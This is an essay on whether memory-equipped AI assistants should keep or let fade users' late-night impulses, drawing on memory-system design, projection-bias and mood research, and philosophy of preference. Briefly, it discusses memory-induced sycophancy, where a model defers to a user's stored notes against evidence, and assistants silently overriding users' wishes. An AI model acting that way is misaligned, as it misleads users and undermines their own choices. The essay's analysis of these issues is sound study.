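# Should AI Assistants Remember Users' Passing Impulses or Let Them Fade?

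## How assistants remember, and what is in dispute

An AI assistant with persistent memory carries information about its user from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT has had such a memory since April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the newest version of that memory. Claude and Gemini now have one too. The appeal is that users don't have to describe their camera, diet or manager more than once.

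But people tell assistants about more than their diet. They complain, make resolutions late at night, and announce decisions they forget within days. An assistant with a memory may keep these statements too and use them weeks later. The dispute is over how much weight to give them against what the same person wants on most other days.

Suppose that at 1:40 a.m. a user writes, "I'm done with this job, help me resign tomorrow." In daytime chats over several months, the same user has planned to stay until they finish a qualification in spring. An assistant can't tell from the wording of the message why the user now wants to resign. They may have had one bad shift and feel differently by breakfast. They may have learned something that afternoon, such as news of a reorganisation, that makes the spring plan pointless. Or they may have hidden their unhappiness in the daytime chats, and this may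 be their first candid message in months.

### From a sentence to a later answer

The word "memory" is a little misleading. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, describe an assistant that "remembers" someone as software that reads selected notes. The underlying language model stays the same from one day to the next, and only the text it receives changes.

The first step is admission, the decision whether to record a statement at all. Users seldom make that decision themselves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the donated chat histories of ChatGPT users and found that the system had initiated 96% of them without a request. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed requests worded differently. The entries are usually paraphrases.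 One in the study records that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". For the message at 1:40 a.m., the note might read "User wants to resign" or "User is unhappy at work", which both omit the time, or "User said at 1:40 a.m. that they were done with their job", which keeps it.

The note then goes into the memory store, the collection of notes about a user that the assistant keeps between conversations. New notes may merge with old ones or replace them. Some systems also revise notes as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

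Retrieval adds stored notes to the text the model reads before it answers. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for harmful uses of memory, writes the simplest version as *p* = [*M* ‖ *q*], where the prompt *p* is the whole store *M* followed by the user's new question *q*. In such a system, the prompt includes a note about resigning even when the user asks for a soup recipe. Other systems retrieve only some of their notes. *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, loads a profile of the user into every decision but fetches older facts on demand, keeping at most three of twelve candidates.

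Researchers have no common vocabulary for these steps. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three operations: formation turns raw material into candidate notes, evolution merges or discards them, and retrieval picks what the model will see. Another survey, *Learning to Remember* (2026), also lists compression and forgetting. The terms in *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) and *The Future of Personal AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026) correspond roughly as follows.

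| Step | Hu and colleagues | Tao and colleagues | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | formation | capture | observation |
| Storage | evolution | update | digestion |
| Retrieval | retrieval | recall | serving |
| Answer | action | question answering | no separate term |

Assistants lose information when they save and retrieve it. Tao and colleagues tested 20 language models on long synthetic conversations and scored the steps separately. When the researchers supplied the right notes, the models answered between 79% and 96% of questions correctly. When a model had to build and search its own store, average accuracy fell to 48% for models with openly available weights and 57% for proprietary ones. On average, the models saved fewer than a fifth of the entries that the annotators had marked for keeping. Real users may talk differently from generated ones, but the result suggests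 that, in the case of the resignation, a store could easily contain the outburst but not the months of planning that would put it in proportion.

### States, wishes and preferences

A momentary state is a mood, urge or bodily condition, such as exhaustion at 1:40 a.m., that lasts minutes to days and affects what a person says. An expressed wish is anything a user says they want, whether or not they would stand by it later. An endorsed preference is a wish the person still accepts as their own when calm, informed and reflecting on it.

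The assistant has direct access only to expressed wishes, such as "Help me resign tomorrow" and the plan to stay until spring. It can only infer from the hour and the phrasing that the user was exhausted. It must also infer that the spring plan is an endorsed preference, which is reasonable because the user has returned to it in daylight for months. But the user may have been calm each time and still uninformed, if they didn't know the employer was about to close the department.

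A wish can be real even if a momentary state prompted it. Some people leave bad jobs in anger and remain glad they did. The state explains why someone expressed the wish at that moment, but not whether they will stand by it.

Existing classifications draw this line somewhat differently. Dash and colleagues count desires and intentions among the more durable mental states, and emotions and perceptions among the transient ones. Their scheme would class a wish to resign as durable, whatever time of night the user expressed it. A labelling rule in *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark on how stored notes affect the variety of a model's answers, errs in the opposite direction. It accepts only a "clear and stable user preference" and excludes transient emotions and one-off requests for help. The rule might treat "I'm done with this job" as a transient emotion and "help me resign tomorrow" as a one-off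 request, and so discard both even if the user had really decided to resign.

Stanford HAI's report from a March 2026 workshop on personal memory recommends that designers keep what users declare strictly separate from what models infer. This would prevent an inference such as "User is burnt out" from being mistaken for something the user said, but it would not show whether users meant what they said.

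### Four kinds of forgetting

People who want impulses to "fade" may have any of four things in mind.

The assistant may never record the statement. Claude's incognito chats work this way, as do ChatGPT's temporary chats, which neither create nor update memories. However, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat can still use existing memories if the user chooses that at the start.

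Decay is a planned reduction in a note's influence over time. The note about resigning might drop below newer notes in the ranking until the assistant no longer retrieves it. It may well still exist, and a search could find it.

Deletion removes the note, but copies may remain. OpenAI warns that deleting a conversation may leave behind a memory that came from it, as does Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A user who wakes up embarrassed and deletes the 1:40 a.m. chat may therefore leave "wants to resign" in the assistant's memory. In ChatGPT, they would also have to delete the saved memory, and OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days.

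Finally, the assistant may keep the statement but not use it. Claude's "Pause memory" keeps existing notes but stops Claude from reading them or adding more, whereas "Reset memory" permanently deletes them. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" is weaker because it reduces later references to a piece of information without deleting the source. Even with memory off, OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

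Decay reduces an outdated note's influence on later answers, but it doesn't help a user who fears that someone else will read the note. Deletion helps that user, but it also removes the evidence of a pattern, so the assistant can't distinguish the fourth such night from the first.

### What the assistant could do with the message

At least five responses are open to the designer of an assistant that receives the resignation message.

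1. Treat it as a new preference. "Resign" replaces "stay until spring" because it is more recent. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, rewards this rule in an example about films: a user drops the director Nicholas Ray, later switches from James Stewart to Joan Crawford, and should then get a Crawford film. A mistake there costs an evening.

2. Use it tonight only. The assistant helps with the letter and adds nothing to the store. *Jarvis* handles spending limits in this way. "Only sixty dollars tonight" stays with tonight's snack order, while "keep forty as my usual limit" goes into the profile, which admits a statement only if the speaker is explicitly giving a lasting fact about themselves or asking the assistant to remember one. But "I'm done with this job" has no "tonight" in it. Grammatically it looks like a lasting fact.

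3. Store it with a short life. The note loses its force after some days or weeks unless the user says something similar again. Somebody has to choose the period, and a fortnight that suits a bad week is too short for a slow burn-out.

4. Keep it as a sign of distress. The note then records how the user felt, and the plan to resign is secondary. *FTA-Mem* (2026), a memory design for long-term psychological support, stores fact, time and affect together and has a separate type for a current state. Such notes would let an assistant notice a run of bad nights. They would also amount to something like a health record for a user who had asked for a letter.

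5. Ask again later. The assistant drafts the letter, leaves it unsent and raises the matter in the morning. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies market memory, observes that a friend "forgets, misremembers, and checks in" and that a log does none of this. Checking in has a price, though: the assistant must keep enough of the message to have something to ask about.

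An assistant can combine these responses. It might write the letter tonight, ask about it at nine, and keep a note that expires in a week. The first response is the hardest to combine with the others because it drops the spring plan based on one sentence.

### The case on each side

The first argument for modelling impulses is that an assistant should respond to what the user is asking for now. If it sets a request aside because of something the user said earlier, it is using their own past against them. The second is that people change. *TransMem* (2026), which proposes a way of retrieving changes of preference, notes that outdated preferences, transient states and current intentions often coexist in the same set of conversations. Answering a question often depends on the update that explains how one replaced another, and a system that filters out anything abrupt may filter out that update.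 The third argument is that remembering impulses can give early warning of distress. Distress may show only in late-night messages, and an assistant that retains none of them cannot notice that they are becoming more frequent.

Defenders of fading can answer that a real change will come up again. If the user still wants to leave on Thursday afternoon, they will say so, and little is lost by waiting. This is a good reply, but it is weaker when users expect the assistant to remember, because they may then mention something important only once. OpenAI encouraged that expectation when it advertised its April 2025 upgrade with the promise, quoted by Gaertner, that "you won't need to repeat yourself as often".

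Their first argument is that stored notes can mislead. A short note leaves out when the user said something and what mood they were in, so a passing impulse reads like a settled fact. The Stanford HAI report describes this as "identity hardening from transient behavior". The error can then reinforce itself. If a note that the user wants to quit their job is in the prompt whenever work comes up, later advice may lean towards leaving, and the user gets the impulse of one bad night back as advice. Pulipaka and colleagues study the broader problem, which they call memory-induced sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or defers to a user because of stored notes about them, against evidence or good judgement.

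The remaining objection is privacy, which is a practical concern for this user. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, warned that a medical disclosure in one chat could surface in a work email drafted in another, and that users had to guess which memories stick. Anthropic has since added a settings page where users can edit or delete each topic Claude has stored. By default, Claude also leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion. A wish to leave one's job is not on that list, and it is close to the "professional context" that Anthropic says Claude does remember. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude Cowork, its tool for office tasks, now uses the same memory, and the company's own example of such a task is drafting an update for the user's manager. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You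 Into Cowork* cites a report in The Register that no setting keeps chat and Cowork memory separate on one account while memory is on. The user could still pause memory or delete the note before asking for that update, but they would have to remember writing the message.

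## How far momentary wishes depart from later ones

A user who asks at 1:40 a.m. for help resigning is also predicting that they will be glad to have left, both tomorrow and for some months afterwards. Economists and psychologists have tested such predictions for decades, though more often with snacks and coffee mugs than with jobs. People tend to let their current feelings shape their plans for later. The size of this error matters more to an assistant than its existence, because it determines how much less weight to give what a user says in a momentary state.

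### Forecasting from inside a state

The economist George Loewenstein described a hot-cold empathy gap, in which people who are calm and comfortable underestimate how much hunger, pain, fear or craving will change their behaviour. People also make the opposite error, planning while hungry or frightened as if they will stay that way. This second error is the obvious worry about a late-night message, but the first may have affected the daytime plan to stay until spring, if the user made it without remembering how bad some nights are.

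Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, fit this gap into a broader pattern. People usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far, so they expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones too closely. Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be the satisfaction that a person gets from *c*, which might be a snack or a job, when in state *s*. Someone now in state *s′* who tries to predict that satisfaction arrives at

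*ũ*(*c*, *s* | *s′*) = (1 − *α*) *u*(*c*, *s*) + *α* *u*(*c*, *s′*)

where *α* lies between 0 and 1. The prediction is a mix of true future taste and present taste. At *α* = 0 it is correct, and at *α* = 1 the person assumes they will feel exactly as they do now.

This could lead a user to resign. In an invented example, staying in the job is worth 7 out of 10 to the user when rested and 2 when exhausted, while leaving is worth 5.5 either way. With *α* = 0.4, the exhausted user expects staying to be worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5, and so prefers to leave. After some sleep, they would prefer to stay, by 7 to 5.5. With *α* = 0.2, the equally tired user expects staying to be worth 6 and keeps the job. In both cases, the user knows they will feel better in the morning but underestimates how much better. A user who writes "I know I'm tired, but I mean it" may therefore be making the same error.

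If the user's state lasts, *s* and *s′* are the same, so *u*(*c*, *s*) equals *u*(*c*, *s′*) and the forecast is correct whatever the value of *α*. For example, a user whose job exhausts them now and will do so every month from now on predicts their later wishes quite well.

Loewenstein and colleagues draw some of their clearest evidence from an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), who asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. The workers chose either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and delivery was due at one of those two times. This is the percentage who picked an unhealthy snack, such as crisps or a chocolate bar:

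| | Would be hungry at delivery | Would be full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The hungry workers allowed for the effect of lunch, but not enough. Far fewer of them chose the unhealthy snack for a time when they would be full than for a time when they would be hungry, but 42% still did, against 26% of those who were full both times. Treating the percentages as the utilities in the formula, which is crude, gives an *α* of about 0.3 for workers who chose while hungry and 0.4 for those who chose while full.

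An experiment with coffee mugs gave a similar figure. People who owned a mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, and people without one would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both groups earned money for accurate guesses, and each still missed by a little under half the gap between the two prices. But they were guessing about other people, and neither mugs nor snacks stir feelings as strong as those after a terrible shift.

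### Coats and convertibles

A cold day makes a coat more attractive but has little bearing on how often the buyer will need it next year. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied real orders of cold-weather items and used returns as a sign that customers had changed their minds. They estimated that ordering on a day that was 30°F colder raised the probability of a return by 3.95%.

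*Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2012) restates this relative increase as 0.57 percentage points, which implies that customers return about 15 items in 100 after the colder day instead of about 14.

Busse and colleagues studied more than forty million vehicle sales at American dealerships between 2001 and 2008. The convertible share of sales rose by 0.22 percentage points, from 2.6%, when the weather was 20°F warmer than normal for the place and season. A snowstorm of about ten inches raised the share of four-wheel-drive vehicles by about 2 points, from 33.5%, over the next two or three weeks.

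The timing of sales rules out the possibility that buyers were only bringing forward a purchase planned for the following week, both for convertibles and for most of the four-wheel-drive effect. Learning about convertibles from a sunny test drive doesn't fully explain the effect either, because people who had already owned one also responded to the weather. Buyers were also more likely to trade a vehicle in quickly if they had bought it on a day of abnormal weather, which is probably the closest thing to a measure of regret in car dealers' records.

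The effects are real but small. The weather accounts for about 8% of convertible sales on the unusually warm day, and the other buyers would presumably have bought one anyway. About 85% of catalogue customers kept what they had ordered on the cold day, though some may have kept a coat they didn't want because returning it was a nuisance. Still, the weather doesn't explain most of these purchases.

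The same percentages may not apply to chat. Buying a car takes hours and a signature, which must put off some people who want one only briefly. Typing a sentence to an assistant takes seconds, so a larger share of the wishes in a chat history may be short-lived.

Loewenstein and colleagues identify a further problem with decisions that are easier to make than to reverse. A shopper with many chances to buy needs only one day of inflated enthusiasm to make a purchase, and can't undo it once the enthusiasm fades. Similarly, an employee can resign on one bad night, and feeling better later doesn't undo the resignation. An assistant's memory may have the same bias if users mention that they are quitting their jobs but not that they feel all right about work.

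### How long an emotion lasts

One answer to this is to wait until the emotion has passed. *Which emotions last longest and why* (Verduyn and Lavrijsen, 2014) gives some idea of how long that might take. In the study, 233 high-school students recalled recent episodes of up to nine emotions each, from a list of 27, and estimated how long each had lasted. The median was 2 hours for the half who counted an emotion as over when they first stopped feeling it, and 5 hours for the half who counted until they had fully recovered from the event.

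Sadness lasted longest, with a median of 48 hours by the first definition and 120 by the second. Shame lasted about half an hour by either. Waiting overnight would therefore be long enough for most episodes of shame or irritation to pass, but many sad users would still be sad the next day. Emotions also tended to last longer if they concerned important events or came with rumination (repetitive, passive dwelling on distress). Most people's jobs are important to them, so the feelings behind a resignation may well last longer than average.

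These medians are rough. For anger, the students who stopped counting at the first lull gave a median of 24 hours, while those who counted until full recovery gave 2 hours, even though full recovery should take longer. Each of these medians comes from only about 36 episodes, so a few unusual answers can change it a lot. The students were also estimating from memory, and people probably remember a dramatic quarrel better than ten minutes of annoyance. Verduyn and Lavrijsen point out that diary studies put the emotions in a consistent order, but this supports the ranking more than the number of hours.

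They also asked only about emotions with a clear beginning, which leaves out low moods that develop gradually over two weeks, and they did not study adults. Even exact durations would show only when the anger ended, and the wish to leave might last longer.

### Is the mind different after midnight?

Most people have had worries that looked enormous at 3 a.m. and manageable at breakfast. In *The Mind After Midnight*, Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues (2022) propose that this happens because people awake during the body's night are in a lower mood, expect too much from risky rewards, and get less restraint from the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in planning and self-control.

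Most suicides happen during the day, when more people are awake. After adjusting for how many people are awake at each hour, researchers found that the risk of suicide was three times as high between midnight and 6 a.m. as at other times. At a supervised drug consumption centre, the risk of opioid overdose was 4.7 times as high at night, even though visitors used less heroin then.

The correction gives the risk per waking person, but it doesn't show that the hour causes the risk, because people awake at 3 a.m. are not a random sample. Many are up because of insomnia, stress, nightmares or drink, all of which Tubbs and colleagues mention. They also acknowledge that the decision-making studies they rely on tested people the day after a sleepless night, and that every part of the hypothesis still needs to be tested empirically. Suicide and overdose are also rare and extreme, so the same multiples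 may not apply to statements about a job.

The differences are much smaller for ordinary mood. Bu, Bone and Fancourt (2025), in *Will things feel better in the morning?*, analysed about 900,000 observations from 49,218 adults in England between March 2020 and March 2022. People reported the best mental health and wellbeing early in the morning and the worst near midnight. The gap reached 10% of a standard deviation for symptoms of depression and anxiety, and 15% for wellbeing. The questions were about the past week, so the time of day seems to have affected how people judged the whole week as well as the moment.

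But a gap of 15% of a standard deviation is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random midnight answer will be worse than a random early-morning answer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Comparing each person's midnight answers only with their own early-morning answers raises this to roughly 57%. The analysis also leaves out the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., when few people responded, so it doesn't cover 1:40 a.m., the time of the resignation message.

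Results from other studies differ on how mood changes over the day. *Soccer results affect subjective well-being, but only briefly*, a smartphone study during the 2014 World Cup, found that wellbeing rose through the day and peaked near midnight, though the correlation was only 0.13. In *Emotional experience in the mornings and the evenings*, participants reported more sadness, anger and fatigue in the evening than in the morning, but less anxiety and about as much regret.

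### Sleep, drink and who is awake

A person writing at 1:40 a.m. is usually short of sleep as well as up late. Groeger, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *Contrasting Effects of Sleep Restriction, Total Sleep Deprivation, and Sleep Timing*, separated the two by having 34 volunteers live on a 28-hour day for a week. The body clock can't adjust to a day that long and stays on a cycle of about 24 hours, so the volunteers were sometimes awake during their body's night even though they had more than nine hours in bed in every cycle.

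Positive moods fell considerably as waking hours moved into the body's night. Hostility and general negative feeling rose less, and fear and guilt hardly changed. In another group of 36, a week of only six hours in bed each night barely changed mood, but about 40 hours without sleep lowered every positive mood and increased hostility.

So the time of day does seem to have an effect of its own, and in the laboratory it reduced enthusiasm more than it caused distress. This could still distort a user's decision about a job if they temporarily lose sight of what they like about it. However, Groeger and colleagues caution that a sleep laboratory lacks the emotional demands of everyday life.

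Night workers complicate this further. *Circadian misalignment increases mood vulnerability in simulated shift work* links worse mood to being awake out of step with the body clock, and many people fail to adapt even after years of night shifts. A nurse who writes at 1:40 a.m. may be in the middle of a normal working day with a body clock still set for sleep.

Tubbs and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents' craving for alcohol also varied with the hour, peaking at 8 p.m. and again at 2 a.m. If drinking explains some of what users write at night, an assistant that discounts late messages will incidentally discount some drunken ones. It will also discount sober messages sent at the same hour and take at face value whatever a user types after drinking at lunch.

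People who are awake at night also differ from everyone else to begin with. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, 252,240 participants called themselves morning people and 150,888 evening people, according to *Using Mendelian Randomisation methods to understand whether diurnal preference is causally related to mental health*. For some evening people, 1:40 a.m. may be an ordinary time to think about work. *Characterizing Sleep Issues Using Twitter* found that users who showed signs of sleep problems posted more during normal sleeping hours, and more negatively.

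In *Active night-time tweeting is associated with meaningfully lower mental wellbeing*, Joinson, Haworth and colleagues (2025) linked the posts of 310 Twitter users to their answers on health questionnaires. Those whose average posting time fell between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. scored noticeably lower, by about four to eight points, on a wellbeing scale that runs from 14 to 70. Yet average posting time explained only 1.9% of the variation in wellbeing and 0.2% of the variation in depressive symptoms, so it is a poor guide to any particular person's mental health. The study also can't establish whether posting at night causes unhappiness or results from it.

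### What people ask at night

The largest set of data on assistants themselves comes from Microsoft. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) used software to classify 37.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Copilot, from January to September 2025. On desktop computers, work and career was the top subject between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy rose in the rankings during the night and remained higher until dawn. On phones, health was the top subject at every hour.

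Costa-Gomes and colleagues interpret the higher night-time rank of religion and philosophy as a turn towards introspection. They may be right, but they report ranks and not shares. Religion and philosophy could climb several places because people ask fewer questions about spreadsheets at night, even if they ask no more about religion or philosophy. Different people may also be using Copilot at 2 a.m. and at 2 p.m.

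The topics people read about on Wikipedia also change with the time of day. *Curious Rhythms* (2023) found that readers look up science and technology mostly in working hours, while reading about fashion, internet culture and comics centres on the hours after midnight. Topics can vary with the date too, as in the Copilot data, where conversations about relationships spike on Valentine's Day. But neither study followed individuals to see whether they still wanted the same things a week later.

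### Wishes that last

Much about a person changes slowly. Bu and colleagues analysed wellbeing data spanning two years, in which differences between people made up 66% to 80% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure. The rest came from the same people giving different answers at different times. Preferences may be more or less stable than wellbeing. Measuring their stability directly would mean asking the same people about the same preference months or years apart, which none of these studies of hunger, weather or mood did.

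The snack experiment gives an indication of how far wishes shift over a single week. Being hungry or full when choosing shifted the result by 16 percentage points in one comparison and 22 in the other. Going by those net figures, roughly four in five workers would have made the same choice in either state, so an assistant that assumed hungry people don't know what they want would misjudge most of them.

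A sudden statement can also be the first sign of a lasting change. The "state" in Loewenstein and colleagues' model includes moods, habits and getting used to new circumstances, and the last two may not reverse. If the user's department really is closing, the new state is permanent and the daytime plan no longer applies.

Even a user who is right that they want to leave for good may overestimate how much happier leaving will make them. People waiting for a kidney transplant overestimated what their quality of life would be a year after receiving one, and patients who didn't get one had underestimated what theirs would be without it.

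### How much the hour adds

The usefulness of a timestamp depends on how many wishes fade regardless of when they were written. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the wishes users express during the day eventually fade. If writing at night doubled the odds that a wish would fade, the share would rise to 46%, so more than half of night-time wishes would still last.

An assistant could be 90% sure from the hour alone that a wish would pass only if the hour raised the odds of that 21-fold. Nothing in the research on mood or purchases suggests an effect that large. The largest multiples are threefold for suicide and 4.7-fold for overdose, and an assistant should be least willing to ignore a message because of its timing when it concerns either of these.

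## Which wishes deserve to count

Even if an assistant could predict which wishes would pass, it would still need a reason to give them less weight. A sudden wish to ring an old friend may be gone by morning, yet most people would be glad to have acted on it. The resignation message is more worrying because the user might disown it later. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to decide which of a person's conflicting wishes should count, and they don't all lead to the same answer about the resignation message.

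### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on that craving, while a willing addict is content with it. For Frankfurt, the unwilling addict who takes the drug acts on a desire that is not fully their own.

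Frankfurt used this idea to explain free will, but it also applies to welfare. If the user adds, "I always want to run when things get hard, and I hate it," they have disowned the wish to resign, whereas if they add, "I'm sick of talking myself into staying," they have disowned the spring plan. A note that reads "User wants to resign" would leave out either remark.

Most users don't say whether they want to have the wish they express, and those who do may be speaking from the same mood. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asked why a second-order desire should have special authority when it is just one more desire. If it needs a third-order desire to back it up, that one will need a fourth. Frankfurt answered that the series stops when a person identifies decisively with one desire and sees no further question to ask. But people can also identify decisively with a desire when they are tired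 and angry.

### Calm and informed

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a different test in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in the best state of mind for rational choice. Endorsed preferences are close to these true preferences.

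In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed self would advise, which may differ from what the informed self would do. For example, a fully informed version of a user might be confident enough to resign tomorrow without another job, yet advise the actual user, who lies awake worrying about rent, to wait until spring.

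It is tempting to think that any test based on calm judgement favours the spring plan. It may not. In the earlier invented example, staying was worth 7 on a rested day and 2 on an exhausted one, against 5.5 for leaving. A calm, informed user should count the exhausted days as well as the rested ones. If the job exhausts them for a share *p* of the time, staying is worth

7(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 7 − 5*p*

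which falls below 5.5 once *p* exceeds 0.3. With more than three bad days in ten, the calm judgement is to leave. Distrusting what someone concludes while exhausted is therefore quite different from ignoring how often they are exhausted, and an assistant that discards every late-night complaint will do both.

These tests are hard to apply in practice because nobody can consult the fully informed self. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that such a person is possible, because nobody could hold in mind what it is like to live each of the lives open to them and then compare them fairly. An assistant with a few dozen notes can help when one particular fact is missing, such as the news that the department is closing, but it can only guess what the user would want if they knew everything.

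### Leaving out suspect choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to do without this imaginary person by starting from the choices people actually make. They describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* covers circumstances, such as the time of day or the order of a menu, that may sway the choice without changing the options. Option *x* is unambiguously better than option *y*, written *x* ≻ *y*, if the person never picks *y* when *x* is available in any situation the analyst admits as evidence.

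An analyst could treat the user's messages as choices between staying and resigning. The user chooses to stay during the day and to resign at 1:40 a.m., so neither option is unambiguously better. Staying ranks higher if the analyst excludes the night-time choice, and resigning does if the analyst excludes the daytime choices instead.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore ask for evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as signs that someone misread the options or couldn't process the information in front of them. Their earlier paper, *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), describes one such case, in which cues linked to past drug use disrupt an addict's forecast of how pleasant the next dose will be. The addict may then take the drug regardless of what they would prefer on reflection.

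The case against the 1:40 a.m. message is weaker. Projection bias is a forecasting error, so it could justify dropping a choice, but its measured effects are modest and the hour alone is weak evidence. The daytime choices might also fail the same standard if the user made them without knowing about the closure. If the assistant drops nothing, it has no ranking, which may accurately describe someone who is torn.

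### No inner rational agent

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the practice of removing errors from people's choices to reveal their underlying preferences. Their *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) discusses a standard example in which a cafeteria customer takes whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. Many behavioural economists would treat this as a sign of error and ask what the customer would choose with complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, assuming that the question has a single answer.

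Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden imagine a customer with exactly these powers, whom they call SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner might still choose differently at the two counters, because seeing the cake first may make it more appealing, and acting on that feeling involves no false belief or error in logic.

Anyone who expects a single answer, they argue, is picturing a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with what it wants. Psychologists have not found such an agent. The same processes of attention, appetite and memory lead the customer to choose the cake one day and the fruit another, and there is no reason to think that a separate part of the mind holds a consistent ranking that these processes corrupt. If there is no such ranking, the modeller has supplied the consistency of a "purified" preference rather than discovered it in the customer.

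The same could be true of the job. Even if the user were well rested and fully informed about the company's plans, leaving might still look better on days when they think about the last shift, and staying on days when they think about their colleagues. An assistant that records "deep down, the user wants to stay until spring" would be making this up. Gaertner similarly complains that the content of memory logs is "less what you said than what a system decided you meant".

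A more modest reply is that people can be wrong about facts, whatever their inner preferences. Lonnie was wrong about milk, and a user who plans to stay in a department that is about to close is wrong about the department. An assistant can correct the user's mistake by mentioning the closure, without any theory of their inner self. Bernheim takes a related position in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). He accepts that people may not form a judgement until they face a choice, and would set aside only choices in which they misunderstood the options.

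Many wishes are also steadier than the cafeteria example suggests. Most of the office workers in the snack experiment would apparently have made the same choice hungry or full, so an assistant doesn't need to invent a preference for people like them. But designers look for a theory because other wishes do conflict.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes instead to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they may turn out to want. An assistant following this rule would help with the letter tonight and with the spring plan tomorrow, but it would have less guidance on how to rank its notes. Helping with the letter could also remove an opportunity, because the user may not be able to stay once the employer has accepted it.

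### When the late statement is the truer one

What people say during the day may reflect what they want less accurately than what they say at night. Suppose a user spends the afternoon asking for help with an anniversary trip, then writes at 2 a.m. that they have wanted to leave their partner for years. They may have kept quiet earlier because their partner was sitting beside them, because they felt guilty, or because they would have to act once they said it. Tiredness or drink then weakened their restraint. In that case, the user is calm by day partly because they avoid the subject, so a test that favours calm statements will favour the ones that leave it out.

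Nomy Arpaly makes a case for trusting some impulses in *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000). Her character Emily has always believed that she should take a doctorate in chemistry, but she becomes restless and sad once she is in the programme. She has good reasons to feel this way, since the research doesn't suit her talents and she has little in common with the people who thrive there, but she never considers these reasons when she deliberates. One day she quits on impulse and thinks she is being irrational. Arpaly argues that Emily's feelings had responded to her reasons better than her deliberation had.

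The main reply is that someone can be honest at 2 a.m. about being miserable and still be wrong about what would help. Emily's impulse was good because Arpaly's story gave her good reasons for it. Another student might have had the same feelings during a dull winter in a programme that suited her well, and an assistant reading her messages would see the feelings but not how well the programme suited her.

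This reply is convincing against treating the late statement as final, but it gives no reason to discard it. The message about the partner is evidence of what the user might endorse if they could think it over somewhere safe and private. Other signs, such as questions about one-bedroom flats, would strengthen that evidence. An assistant that drops the message as a passing mood won't connect it to those questions.

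### Whose decision it is

All these theories could justify overruling people for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that others could seize a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because the person did not want to fall into the river. But if the danger was not certain, Mill thought others should only warn the person and let them decide. He made exceptions for children, the delirious, and people in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty".

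Applying the last exception to the user at 1:40 a.m., as a defender of fading might, would stretch it a long way. People are often upset when they make the most important decisions of their lives. If an upset tone were enough for the exception to apply, an assistant could disregard most resignations and nearly all separations.

Critics can add that silently discounting a wish is worse than openly disagreeing with it. A user can argue with a friend who says, "You'll feel differently tomorrow," but not with a lower score in a ranking they don't know about.

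The usual defence of ranking a user's wishes is that some ranking is unavoidable. A memory store that puts the newest note first favours the resignation, and one that counts repetitions favours the spring plan. This is true, but it only justifies having a ranking, not hiding it from the user. A better defence is that the assistant can help with a wish tonight without letting it influence later help. It can write the letter when asked and still decline to treat "wants to resign" as a settled fact next month. The user is still free to act tonight and loses something only if they expected the assistant to remember, which is a good reason to tell them how it will treat the wish later.

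### Adapted preferences and changed people

A preference can be stable, calm and sincere because a person has stopped hoping for anything better. Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. The user may plan to stay until spring because three failed applications have convinced them that nobody else would hire them. The plan could then pass every test of calm and consistency, and the outburst at 1:40 a.m. might be the only sign of what they wanted before they gave up.

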